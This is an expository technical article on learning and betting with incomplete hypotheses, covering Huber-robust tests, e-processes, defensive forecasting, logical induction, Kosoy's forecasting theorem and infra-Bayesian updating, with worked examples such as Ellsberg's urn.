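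Peter Huber's original purpose, in a 1965 paper, was to protect tests from bad data. The ordinary test multiplies likelihood ratios, so a single observation with a ratio near zero can wipe out all the evidence before it. In the repeated-bits example, a bettor who stakes everything on a match doubles the money each time but loses it all after one copying error. The hypothesis can instead be weakened to "each pair matches with probability at least 0.99". Against an alternative that gives a match probability of at most 0.5, a match then multiplies the wealth by 1.98 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.02. Ten matches give 926 instead of 1,024, and an error divides the wealth by 50 instead of reducing it to zero. Huber's general solution likewise keeps each likelihood ratio between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling.

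In *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, Saha and Ramdas (2024) turned Huber's statistic into an e-process. The e-process remains valid even if an adversary chooses how to corrupt each observation after seeing the earlier ones, as long as the observation's distribution stays within a fixed distance of the hypothesis.

### When no such pair exists

The theory no longer depends on Huber and Strassen's condition. In *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024) let the tested hypothesis be any set of distributions and the rival be any single distribution Q. They prove, with no further assumptions, that there is a safe bet with payoff X* such that the expected value of X/X* under Q is at most 1, where X is what any other safe bet pays. X* therefore has the largest expected logarithm under Q, which gives the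 fastest long-run growth if the bettor reinvests everything in each round.

In ordinary cases the best bet is the likelihood ratio between Q and the completion closest to Q in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let Q be any process whose pairs match with probability 0.9. The closest process that matches with probability at most 0.6 matches with probability exactly 0.6 and otherwise copies Q, including on all the odd-numbered bits. The odd-numbered bits therefore cancel, and the factors are again 1.5 and 0.25. This cancellation follows from looking for the best bet, whereas an orthodox Bayesian can get it only by deciding to give both hypotheses the same completion.

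The completion has to be chosen before the data arrive. Universal inference, another general method, divides the rival's probability for the data by the highest probability that any completion gives them in hindsight. This gives a valid e-process for almost any hypothesis, but it works badly for incomplete ones. In the example with 18 matches and 2 mismatches, the best completion in hindsight predicted every odd-numbered bit and both mismatches with certainty. If Q treats the odd-numbered bits as fair flips, the wealth comes to about 0.000014 instead of 92, mostly because Q gives only even odds on twenty bits that neither hypothesis is about. Larsson and colleagues show that some other safe bet always does at least as well as universal inference and sometimes better.

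A bet designed for the hardest case also gains less than it could when the true case is easier. If pairs match 99% of the time, the bet designed for 90% adds 0.39 to the logarithm of the bettor's wealth per pair on average, while a bettor who knew the true rate would add 0.46. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, avoid most of this loss by estimating the true distribution from past observations and placing the bet that would be best if the estimate were right. They test the hypothesis that a distribution over finitely many outcomes lies within a given distance of a stated one (for example, that the match probability is between 0.4 and 0.6) against all other distributions. With two outcomes, the expected shortfall relative to a bettor who knows the true rate is at most ln(n + 1) after n observations. In the example, the adaptive bettor is ahead of the fixed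 bet, on average, within sixty pairs. The bound on the shortfall assumes that the true rate stays constant, but the bet is safe without that assumption.

### Markets with more than one equilibrium

Economists encounter incomplete hypotheses when a theory allows several outcomes but does not specify how often each occurs. The usual example is two firms deciding whether to enter a market. Suppose that each firm's profit if alone is drawn evenly from the range between −£1 million and £1 million, independently of the other's, and that a competitor would reduce it by £0.5 million. In one market in sixteen, both firms would make between zero and £0.5 million alone, so either could enter profitably, but both would lose money if they both entered. There are then two equilibria, one with each firm as the sole entrant, and the theory does not determine which will occur.

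If competition had no effect on profits, each firm would enter half the time, and all four outcomes would be equally likely. The table compares the two hypotheses.

| Outcome | Probability if competition has no effect | Probability if it costs £0.5 million | Factor for a bet on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 4/16 | 4/16 | 1 |
| Both enter | 4/16 | 1/16 | 0.25 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 4/16 | 5/16 to 6/16 | 1.375 |
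| Only firm 2 enters | 4/16 | 5/16 to 6/16 | 1.375 |

The least favourable completion divides the ambiguous markets evenly between the firms, so each sole-entry outcome has probability 5.5/16. The bet then multiplies the stake by 5.5/4 = 1.375 whichever firm enters alone, so its growth rate doesn't depend on which firm enters the ambiguous markets. If competition does cost £0.5 million, about 35 markets are typically enough to multiply the stake by a hundred.

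Econometricians had often assumed that whatever settles the ambiguous cases works the same way in every market, and independently across markets. In 2016, Larry Epstein, Hiroaki Kaido and Kyoungwon Seo objected that a theory that doesn't specify how the selection works gives no grounds for that assumption. For example, firm 1 might always win in one region and firm 2 in another. They constructed confidence regions for the parameters of such models that remain valid in large samples when the selection varies and is correlated across markets in unknown ways. To do this, they used a central limit theorem for belief functions, which are lower probabilities like those in the table. The lower probability of an event is the chance that the theory rules out every outcome outside it. All belief functions are convex capacities, so Huber and Strassen's theorem applies to them, and in 2019 Kaido and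 Yi Zhang used it to build likelihood-ratio tests for incomplete economic models, including tests of whether firms affect one another's profits at all.

### Evidence without a forecast

Betting can handle hypotheses that specialists cannot, but its output is less useful to someone who has to make a prediction. A wealth of 92 is strong evidence against "at most 0.6", but it doesn't determine what probability to give to a match in the next pair. That probability could be anything from 0.9 to 1 under the rival and anything from 0 to 0.6 under the tested hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues caution that an e-value is the outcome of a bet, whereas a Bayes factor multiplies prior odds, and that the two generally differ when the tested hypothesis is a set.

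The rival may also be false. If pairs match 80% of the time, which neither hypothesis allows, the fixed bet still makes money, but at 75% it loses money. At a steady rate of 75%, an adaptive bettor would eventually grow rich by betting against both hypotheses, and so would discover that both are wrong without a catch-all. But the winnings are only evidence against the two hypotheses. To get a forecast from them, one would have to look for probabilities at which such a bettor could no longer win.

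## Forecasting so that no partial hypothesis can profit by betting

Here a forecaster is any rule that issues probabilities, and a gambler is any rule that bets against them at the odds they imply. A forecaster that can anticipate the bets against it can announce probabilities at which no gambler makes money. Kosoy used this idea to prove that a single forecaster can learn every true hypothesis on a countable list of incomplete ones.

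### One gambler and one forecast

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studied the simplest version. The forecaster announces a probability p that the next bit will be a one. A ticket costs p and pays 1 if the bit is a one. Before the announcement, the gambler declares a function S(p), the number of tickets it will buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers for sales. If the bit is y, the gambler gains S(p) × (y − p).

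They proved that if S is continuous, the forecaster can always choose p so that the gambler gains nothing, whatever the bit turns out to be. If S is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price and there is no bet. If S is positive at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and the gambler pays 1 for each ticket, which is the most it can return. If S is negative at every price, the forecaster announces 0, and the gambler gives tickets away. These are the only cases, because a continuous function that is positive at some prices and negative at others must be zero somewhere in between.

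Suppose the hypothesis is that each even-numbered bit matches the one before it with probability at least 0.9, and p is now the forecast for a match. One suitable gambler tolerates errors of up to 0.1, so it buys 0.8 − p tickets when p is below 0.8 and none otherwise. The last column of the table assumes that the true probability of a match is 0.9, the lowest the hypothesis allows.

| Forecast | Tickets bought | Gain if the bits match | Gain if they differ | Expected gain |
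|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only this gambler to satisfy, the forecaster announces 0.8 or more from the start, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The forecaster begins to learn when gamblers disagree. Suppose a second gambler represents the hypothesis that the probability of a match is at most 0.6, and sells p − 0.7 tickets when p is above 0.7. At a forecast of 0.75, the first gambler buys 0.05 tickets and the second sells 0.05, so their combined gain is zero whatever happens. If the bits match 90% of the time, the second gambler's hypothesis is false, and it steadily loses money to the first. Once it has used up its budget, its bets no longer hold the forecast down, and the forecast can rise to 0.8.

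The result requires the gambler's purchases to vary continuously with the forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid imagined a world in which the outcome is one if the forecast is below 0.5 and zero otherwise. A gambler who buys a ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise gains at least 0.5 every round, whatever the forecast. But this gambler's purchases jump from 1 to −1 at 0.5. A continuous gambler would have to buy nothing at some forecast near 0.5, and the forecaster would announce that forecast. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can measure forecasts only with finite precision could not detect the remaining error. A forecaster that must also guard against gamblers whose purchases jump apparently has to randomise its forecasts, although a little randomness is enough.

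### Choosing what to test

The quality of the forecasts depends on what the gamblers test. If they test only whether the forecasts are right on average, the forecaster can satisfy them by announcing only zeros and ones. It announces 1 when the bits so far add up to more than the forecasts so far, and 0 when they add up to less. The two totals never differ by more than 1, but the forecasts are useless. A better test is whether, for example, ones appear in about 30% of the rounds with forecasts near 0.3.

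Vovk and colleagues turned this better test into an algorithm called K29 and ran it on a thousand random bits, followed by a thousand zeros and a thousand ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again when the ones began, pausing near one half. Laplace's rule weights all past bits equally, so its forecast was still about 0.25 at the end of the zeros and only about 0.5 at the end of the ones.

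*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Leonid Levin with essentially introducing the continuous version of defensive forecasting, which others later rediscovered. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, showed that for binary outcomes the method matches the guarantee of a leading algorithm for combining experts. It also works when the experts' advice depends continuously on the learner's own forecast. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey the algorithms derived from it, many of which achieve some form of calibration.

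The most important extension for incomplete hypotheses is one that *Predictions as statements and decisions* attributes to Akimichi Takemura in 2004. The forecaster announces a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the outcomes can form any compact metric space, such as the space of infinite bit sequences. The forecaster can still prevent the gambler's capital from ever increasing.

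### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar method to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about such statements, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2.

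"Logical Induction" interprets probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and traders buy and sell shares while a slow process of deduction produces theorems. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices against which no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

A trader can profit from a partial pattern. Suppose a program's output is always between 0 and 9. Without predicting which digit will appear, a trader can buy shares in "the nth output is between 0 and 9" whenever they are cheap. Deduction eventually confirms each of these statements, so the prices must approach a dollar to stop the trader from profiting without limit. They can do so long before anyone has had time to run the program.

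The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, limits their budgets and combines their trades into a single trader, with weights that halve from one trader to the next. On day n, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the total gain never reaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

### A theorem for lists of incomplete hypotheses

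Kosoy adapted this construction to random observations. After each observation, the forecaster issues a distribution over the entire infinite sequence, consistent with the data so far. Take any countable list of incomplete hypotheses. The theorem is that there is a forecaster such that, for every hypothesis M on the list and every completion μ of M, if μ generates the data, then with μ-probability 1

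dₙ(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0.

Here Fₙ is the forecast after n observations, Mₙ is the set of distributions that M allows given those observations, and dₙ is the distance from the forecast to the nearest member of that set. The completion can be arbitrarily complicated.

The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. For two distributions P and Q it is

d(P, Q) = max ( E_P[f] − E_Q[f] ),

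where f ranges over all bets whose largest payoff plus steepest slope is at most 1. The slope measures how much the payoff changes between two sequences, relative to how far apart they are. Total variation, the measure in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, has no limit on the slope. Consider two forecasts, each certain of one particular sequence, where the sequences agree on the first million bits and differ on the next. In total variation, the forecasts are as far apart as possible. In the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance they almost coincide, because sequences that agree for so long count as close together, and no bet with a limited slope can pay very differently on them. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about events that depend on the entire future, such as the long-run frequency of ones.

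If the scale for measuring distance were fixed, convergence would be trivial. After a million observations, any two forecasts consistent with the data agree on the first million bits, so they are close together whatever they predict next. Kosoy therefore rescales the distance at every step. In the repeated-bits example, two sequences are at distance 1 if they first differ at the next bit, 1/2 if at the bit after that, 1/4 if at the one after that, and so on.

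If the forecast is within 0.01 of the repeated-bits hypothesis at the start of a pair, the definition implies that the forecast probability of a match is at least 0.975 in that pair, 0.915 in the next and 0.675 in the one after that. It implies nothing about later pairs. But as the distance tends to 0, the forecast probability of a match tends to 1 for any pair a fixed number of steps ahead.

The set Mₙ also needs a definition. If only finitely many observations are possible at each step, the smallest suitable set is essentially what the generalized Bayes rule produces, plus any limits of the resulting distributions. This breaks down when the observations are continuous quantities such as temperatures, since every exact reading may have probability 0. Kosoy therefore allows any rule that assigns a set of distributions to each possible history and meets three conditions:

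- Each set is convex.
- If a sequence of histories converges, and distributions taken from their sets converge too, then the limiting distribution belongs to the set for the limiting history.
- For each completion of M, the conditional distribution given the history belongs to the assigned set, except on histories that together have probability 0 under that completion.

Such a rule is called a *regular upper bound*. "Upper" means that the sets may be larger than necessary. For example, a rule that assigns the set of all distributions to every history meets the conditions, but the theorem then guarantees nothing.

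Because of this link with the generalized Bayes rule, belief inertia can return. If the only hypothesis on the list is that a coin has some fixed bias, its convex set includes every prior over the bias, and the theorem does not guarantee that the forecast will approach the coin's true bias.

The remedy is to list narrower hypotheses, such as "every flip has a probability of heads between 0.69 and 0.71", one for each interval with rational endpoints. There are only countably many of these. A coin with bias 0.7 satisfies every hypothesis whose interval contains 0.7. The forecast for the next flip has to approach each of these intervals, so it converges to 0.7. The same argument works for an irrational bias. If the bias drifts forever between 0.69 and 0.71, the forecast still converges to that interval.

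### Why the forecast has to converge

The proof assigns each hypothesis a series of gamblers with tolerances ε of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each gambler bets only when the forecast is more than ε away from Mₙ.

A suitable bet always exists because Mₙ is convex. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a flat boundary can separate Mₙ from a forecast at a positive distance from it, and that boundary corresponds to a bet worth more under every member of Mₙ than under the forecast. For example, suppose the forecast for the noisy sensor gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. A ticket that pays £1 if a occurs then costs 2p, but it is worth at least 10p under every completion of the hypothesis.

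There may be no such bet if the set is not convex. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the forecast is 0.5. On average, buying tickets on heads loses money if the probability is 0.2, and selling them loses money if it is 0.8.

If the forecast is at distance r from Mₙ, the gambler's bet has size at most r − ε, and its expected profit is at least ½(r − ε)r under every member of Mₙ. The gambler in the table follows this pattern. If we measure distance as a difference in probability, a forecast of 0.5 gives r = 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the expected profit must be at least 0.06, and the gambler's is at least 0.12. The stake shrinks to zero as r approaches ε, which makes the gambler continuous.

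Kosoy then combines all the gamblers into a single pool. Each gambler becomes a blend of versions with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a version stops betting when it could lose more than its budget. The kth gambler enters the pool with weight 1/k². Under these weights, the pool can never lose more than π⁴/36, or about 2.7.

The next step is to find a forecast that the pool cannot win against. The pool's bet against any given forecast pays the most on certain sequences. The Kakutani-Glicksberg-Fan fixed-point theorem shows that some forecast puts all its probability on the sequences where the bet against it pays the most. The price of a bet is its expected payoff under the forecast, so the price of this bet equals its highest possible payoff, and the pool can at best break even. With a single bit, this gives the same three cases as before.

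The pool therefore never gains, and the other gamblers together never lose more than 2.7, so a gambler with weight w can never gain more than 2.7/w. For the tenth gambler, the limit is about 270.

Suppose that M is true. Whenever one of M's gamblers bets, the gambler's expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. As the total wagered grows, the expected gain grows at least in proportion, while the effect of luck grows more slowly. Kosoy divides the betting into blocks in which the gambler wagers at least one unit. After k blocks, the probability of falling more than k^(3/4) short of the expected gain is at most e^(−√k/18). These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 such a shortfall occurs only finitely often. A gambler who wagered an unlimited total would therefore make unlimited profits, which is impossible against this forecaster. So the total wagered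 is finite and the individual wagers shrink to zero. It follows that, for any number greater than ε, the forecast's distance from Mₙ eventually stays below it. Since M has a gambler for every tolerance 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the distance tends to 0.

Bets on distant bits stay open for a long time, so a gambler who kept adding them could run out of money before any paid out. The gamblers therefore place a new bet only when the total value of their earlier bets is uncertain by at most one unit.

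### What changes compared with specialists and conditioning

Unlike specialists, gamblers can bet on distant observations and can represent hypotheses that restrict only some feature of an observation. For example, if the possible symbols are 0 to 3, one hypothesis might give "odd" a probability of 0.9 and another might give "at least 2" a probability of 0.9. A forecast that gives probability 0.8 to the symbol 3 and 0.1 each to 1 and 2 satisfies both.

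Unlike the results on Solomonoff's normalised mixture, the theorem also covers patterns that fix only probabilities, such as pairs that match 90% of the time. But this forecaster is guaranteed to learn a pattern only if somebody has put that pattern on its list, a restriction the mixture does not have.

Kosoy's forecaster issues one distribution, which has to approach every true hypothesis on the list. It does not compute a posterior over hypotheses, so compatible hypotheses do not have to split probability between them. The empty hypothesis does no harm, because its gamblers never find a forecast to bet against. A bad guess about the odd-numbered bits does not harm the repeated-bits hypothesis either, because its gamblers need only bet on matches.

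The forecaster still has to give probabilities for the odd-numbered bits. If no true hypothesis on the list restricts them, these probabilities are by-products of the fixed point, and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. A reader who sees only the forecast cannot tell which of its probabilities are based on evidence, whereas a credal set would show the difference. The forecast also does not reveal which hypotheses are true. The construction does not require tomorrow's forecast to be today's forecast conditioned on the new observation.

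### Missing rates and algorithms

The theorem shows that a suitable forecaster exists, but not how to compute its forecasts or how many observations it needs. The limit on each gambler's profit does not directly give that number, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that in their setting no such number can be computed in general. If one could calculate how long the price of any given theorem takes to approach a dollar, one could also decide which statements are provable, and no algorithm can do that. This argument depends on provability being undecidable, so it does not rule out useful convergence rates for forecasts of observations.

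For single bits, the computation is easy. Vovk and colleagues found each K29 forecast to within about a thousandth by halving an interval ten times. For distributions over many outcomes, *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* suggests that defeating a modest number of easily computed gamblers is intractable in general, because it means finding a fixed point, which is often as hard as finding an equilibrium in a game. Bayesian inference, by contrast, is efficient for a modest number of hypotheses whose predictions are easy to compute. The paper also suggests that the forecasting problem is tractable for a large class of gamblers, probably including those that represent incomplete hypotheses.

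These gaps affect one of the main arguments for the method. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the institute that supported the work, presents incomplete models as a way for an agent to predict environments at least as complex as itself. The theorem allows the true process to be far more complex than any hypothesis on the list. But Kosoy explicitly leaves computational complexity out of the analysis, so it remains unproven that an agent with limited computing power could run such a forecaster.

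The forecaster also depends on the choice of distances, which determines how far ahead its forecasts become reliable. With the halving scale, they become reliable for any fixed number of steps ahead. One could instead choose distances under which, after n bits, all of the next n bits count equally. The forecast probability that every pair in that growing stretch matches would then have to tend to 1. This gives a different forecaster, and without a convergence rate we cannot compare how quickly the two learn.

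Some later work does provide rates and algorithms, though for a narrower kind of hypothesis. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers hypotheses that specify which labels are possible for each item but give them no probabilities. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be a moment from now, but they do not determine what the driver will do. The learner predicts a set of labels. The prediction is correct if it includes the label that appears and no label that the true hypothesis excludes, so the learner can't avoid mistakes by always predicting every label.

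The smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the list of hypotheses. For any finite list, it stays below the number of hypotheses.

That number can be much larger than for complete hypotheses. Suppose there are a thousand items, and the kth hypothesis is that item k always has label 1, with no restriction on the other items. If the kth hypothesis is true and the learner allows both labels for item k, the prediction is wrong every time, but no observed label contradicts it. If the learner allows only label 1 and a 0 appears, that mistake eliminates just one hypothesis. An adversary can force 999 mistakes. With a thousand complete hypotheses that each predict a single label, a learner who follows the majority of those not yet refuted makes at most nine mistakes. These results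 cover the repeated-bits hypothesis but not the noisy sensor, which restricts only probabilities.

Kosoy's forecaster observes but does not act. A learner that acts sees only the results of the action it took, and it needs a way to choose when its hypotheses don't fully specify the consequences. Treating the forecast as an ordinary probability distribution and maximising expected reward would be risky, because the choice might depend on probabilities that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) therefore study learners that choose actions while learning which credal set describes the results.

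## Infra-Bayesian updating

A learner that acts has to rank its options even when its hypotheses leave the results partly open. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of how to do this, called infra-Bayesianism, in a series of essays that began in 2020. A hypothesis is again a convex set of distributions. The learner values a plan by its lower expectation, which is the expected reward under the worst completion, and picks the plan with the highest value. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that the sets come from the existing theory of imprecise probability, and that the main novelty was connecting them to reinforcement learning, the theory of learners that act for reward.

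Kosoy uses the worst completion because it gives a guarantee. If the true process is any completion of the hypothesis, the plan earns at least its lower expectation on average. Ranking plans by their best completion would give no such guarantee.

### Omega's questions

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues for such sets with a betting game. Omega, an excellent predictor, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely. He may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob therefore expects to gain five cents on average by betting, so he bets.

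However, Omega knows both true answers and can predict what Bob would say to each question. Bob would be right about both with probability 1/4. Otherwise Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His expected result per round is

1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475.

The essay calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. Bob's loss isn't strictly guaranteed, since he can win a single round. But over a hundred rounds he loses $47.50 on average, and his chance of finishing ahead is negligible.

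Choosing his answers more carefully doesn't help Bob, because Omega predicts those too. A different probability distribution doesn't help either, as long as Bob assumes that his answer has no bearing on which question he hears or on the truth. For any question, he then assigns a probability of at least one half to either yes or no, so one of the two bets always looks profitable.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that allows for every way Omega might choose the question. If she plans to bet yes on both questions, her worst case is the member of the set under which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Her expected result under that member is again −$0.475. Every other pair of answers has a similar worst case. Declining is worth zero under every member, so she declines.

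A Bayesian can reply that Bob's mistake was his assumption about Omega, which he could correct while keeping a single distribution. Someone who picks the questions and still offers better than even odds probably knows something. If Bob believes Omega looks for a question he will get wrong, his chance of being right is 1/4 whichever answer he gives, so he declines too.

The essay replies that Bob would then have to believe in an odd causal structure, in which his answer affects something already settled. This objection is weak on its own, since an accurate predictor does create such a dependence. Irreflexivity is a more serious problem, because Bob cannot hold an exact hypothesis about a predictor that models him. He can still use a crude hypothesis, such as "I am right a quarter of the time", which is enough in this game. If Omega cheats only in some rounds, by a rule too complicated for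 Bob to compute, Bob will need a different guess. The game therefore doesn't prove that every Bayesian loses money, but Bob is safe only if he guesses Omega's behavior well, while Ingrid doesn't have to guess.

Her caution makes her give up five cents a round if Omega in fact chooses the question at random. She can avoid this loss if she has a coin that Omega cannot predict. If she uses it to choose her answer, she is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, so she gains five cents a round on average even in the worst case. A Bayesian never has a positive reason to use the coin, because under a single distribution a random choice between two answers is worth the average of the two, which is never more than the better one is worth.

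### A hint about Ellsberg's urn

Ingrid could choose her whole plan before the game began. A learner that plans for the worst case runs into problems when it reconsiders its plan after observing something.

The standard illustration extends Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the bettor receives a fixed payment. Otherwise, the bettor learns only that it is not yellow, and chooses between a bet that pays £1 if the ball is black and one that pays £1 if it is red. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) uses a version with 120 balls as its motivating example.

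Suppose that yellow pays £1. A bettor who plans to bet on black wins with any black or yellow ball, and there are exactly 60 of those, so the plan is worth 2/3 of a pound. A bettor who plans to bet on red wins with any red or yellow ball. In the worst case the urn has no yellow balls, so this plan is worth only 1/3 of a pound, and betting on black is better.

Now the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow and applies the generalized Bayes rule, conditioning every distribution in the set. The lowest probability of black is now 0, which occurs if the urn has no black balls. The lowest probability of red is 1/3, which occurs if the urn has 60 black balls. The bettor therefore now prefers red and abandons the plan.

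The bettor switches even though the original plan covered exactly this case. A bettor who foresees the switch knows the final choice will be red, with a value of 1/3 instead of 2/3, and would pay up to a third of a pound in advance to be able to commit to black. These choices are dynamically inconsistent because they don't fit the original plan.

Kosoy explained on AXRP that a plan made for the worst case often spreads its risks over several branches, or possible courses of events. Here, each black ball fewer means one more yellow ball, so the payment for yellow insures a bet on black. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, conditioning removes the yellow branch and its insurance from the calculation.

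### Weighted measures with a constant

Conditioning discards two facts about each member of the set that the bettor needs to stay with the plan: the probability that member assigned to the observation, and how much the plan would have earned under that member if something else had happened.

Kosoy and Appel record both by replacing each probability distribution μ with a pair (λμ, b). Here λ is a weight of at least zero and b is a constant of at least zero. Let f be a payoff, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1 for every possible course of events. The pair gives it the value

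λ × E_μ[f] + b.

The weight records the probability of having reached the present branch, and the constant records the expected reward from the branches that didn't happen. An *infradistribution* is a closed convex set of such pairs, and it values a payoff by the smallest value that any pair gives:

E(f) = min ( λ × E_μ[f] + b ).

It must also give the value 0 to a payoff that is always 0, and the value 1 to a payoff that is always 1. A credal set is the special case in which every weight is 1 and every constant is 0.

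Two different sets of pairs may assign the same value to every payoff. Kosoy and Appel treat such sets as one object by adding to each set every pair that cannot lower the value of any payoff. Some of the added pairs contain negative measure, with a constant large enough to compensate, but they never affect a decision.

An equivalent definition, which Kosoy finds more elegant, doesn't use sets. An ordinary probability distribution assigns expected values to payoffs linearly, so the value of an average of two payoffs is the average of their values. An infradistribution also assigns values to payoffs. If one payoff is at least as high as another in every case, its value must be at least as high too, but the value of an average may exceed the average of the values, as with the two tickets on the repeated bits.

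### The update

Let L be the event the learner observed, and let g be the payoff the learner would have received on the branches that L rules out. The update has three steps.

1. Restrict each measure to L, without rescaling it.
2. Add to each constant the value that the measure gave to g outside L.
3. Subtract one common amount from all the constants, and divide all the weights and constants by one common number, so that a payoff of 0 is again worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is again worth 1.

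Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the first two steps as

(λμ, b) → ( λμL, b + λ × E_μ[(1 − L)g] ),

where L inside the formula is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. This map is linear, so it takes the corners of a set to the corners of the new set. A computer therefore only has to store and update the corners, provided that there are finitely many.

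The effect on values is easier to see with some notation. Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the payoff that equals f if L occurs and g if it doesn't. After the update, the value of f is

E′(f) = ( E⟨f, g⟩ − E⟨0, g⟩ ) / ( E⟨1, g⟩ − E⟨0, g⟩ ).

This formula makes the update dynamically consistent. E⟨f, g⟩ is the value, before the observation, of a plan that yields f if L occurs and g otherwise. Nothing else in the formula depends on f, so updating leaves the ranking of the remaining options unchanged.

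Bayes' rule is a special case. If the set contains a single distribution P, then E⟨f, g⟩ is P(L) × E_P[f | L] plus whatever g contributes outside L. That contribution is the same in all four terms, so it cancels, and

E′(f) = P(L) × E_P[f | L] / P(L) = E_P[f | L].

An ordinary Bayesian can therefore ignore what would have happened otherwise. With several distributions, changing g can change which one is worst, so g's contribution no longer cancels.

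The formula is undefined when E⟨1, g⟩ equals E⟨0, g⟩. For a single distribution, this means L had probability zero. In general, it means nothing the learner receives after observing L can raise the worst case. Otherwise the update behaves much like conditioning, and updating on two events in turn, with the same g, gives the same result as updating once on both.

### The urn again

Suppose that yellow pays £1 and the urn has k black balls. Learning "not yellow" leaves a measure of 1/3 on red and k/90 on black. The constant is the probability of yellow, (60 − k)/90, multiplied by the payment of 1. A bet on black is therefore worth

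k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 2/3

for every k. A bet on red is worth (90 − k)/90, which falls to 1/3 when k is 60. These are the values in the original plan, so the bettor still chooses black.

If yellow pays nothing, all the constants are zero. Before rescaling, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth k/90, which can be as low as 0. A bet that pays £1 for any ball that isn't yellow is worth (30 + k)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so the third step divides everything by 1/3.

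| Payment for yellow | Bet | Value in the plan | After conditioning each member | After the infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | Black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| £1 | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

When yellow pays nothing, all three methods lead to red. For payments in between, the plan and the infra-Bayesian update lead to black if yellow pays more than 50p and to red if it pays less, while conditioning each member always leads to red.

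The value in the last row is 1 because a bet on red and a certain £1 have the same worst case, an urn without black balls, where they pay out on the same 30 balls. It doesn't mean that the bettor has become certain that the ball is red. Values after an infra-Bayesian update are for comparing options within a branch, and in general they can't be read as probabilities of events.

Most people do not seem to choose as the update recommends. In *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) found that more subjects acted in line with consequentialism than with dynamic consistency. Consequentialism here means that choices after an observation depend only on what can still happen. The difference was larger among subjects who disliked unknown probabilities. However, Kosoy and Appel's theory concerns how a learner should behave, not how people do.

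### Which distribution sets the worst case

The payoff g also determines how much credit a distribution gets for predicting the observation well. Suppose a set contains distributions A and B and their averages, and A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 while B gave it 0.01. Intuitively, the learner should take A more seriously, but the generalized Bayes rule treats the two alike.

If the other branches would have paid nothing, the restricted measures have weights of 0.5 and 0.01. The third step divides both by 0.01, and the value of f becomes the smaller of

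50 × E_A[f | L] and E_B[f | L].

The worst case is now nearly always B, which predicted badly. If the other branches would have paid 1, the constants before rescaling are 0.5 and 0.99, and the value of f becomes the smaller of

E_A[f | L] and 0.02 × E_B[f | L] + 0.98.

The worst case is then nearly always A.

Both results make sense for someone choosing a plan in advance. If only this branch gives any reward, the learner expects very little under B, so B is the case that most needs improving. If every other branch gives the full reward, the learner almost certainly receives it under B, so A is the worse case. Neither result is a judgement about which distribution is more likely to be true.

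The essay *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the update with someone looking for a phone in a dark room. The person has two prior distributions over the phone's position, then sees a light blink nearer to one of them. With g = 0, the update looks much like Bayes' rule applied to each prior separately. With g = 1, the total mass attached to the prior that explained the light badly rises sharply. The essay concludes that such an update favours bad explanations, and raises the concern that noise could disrupt the search.

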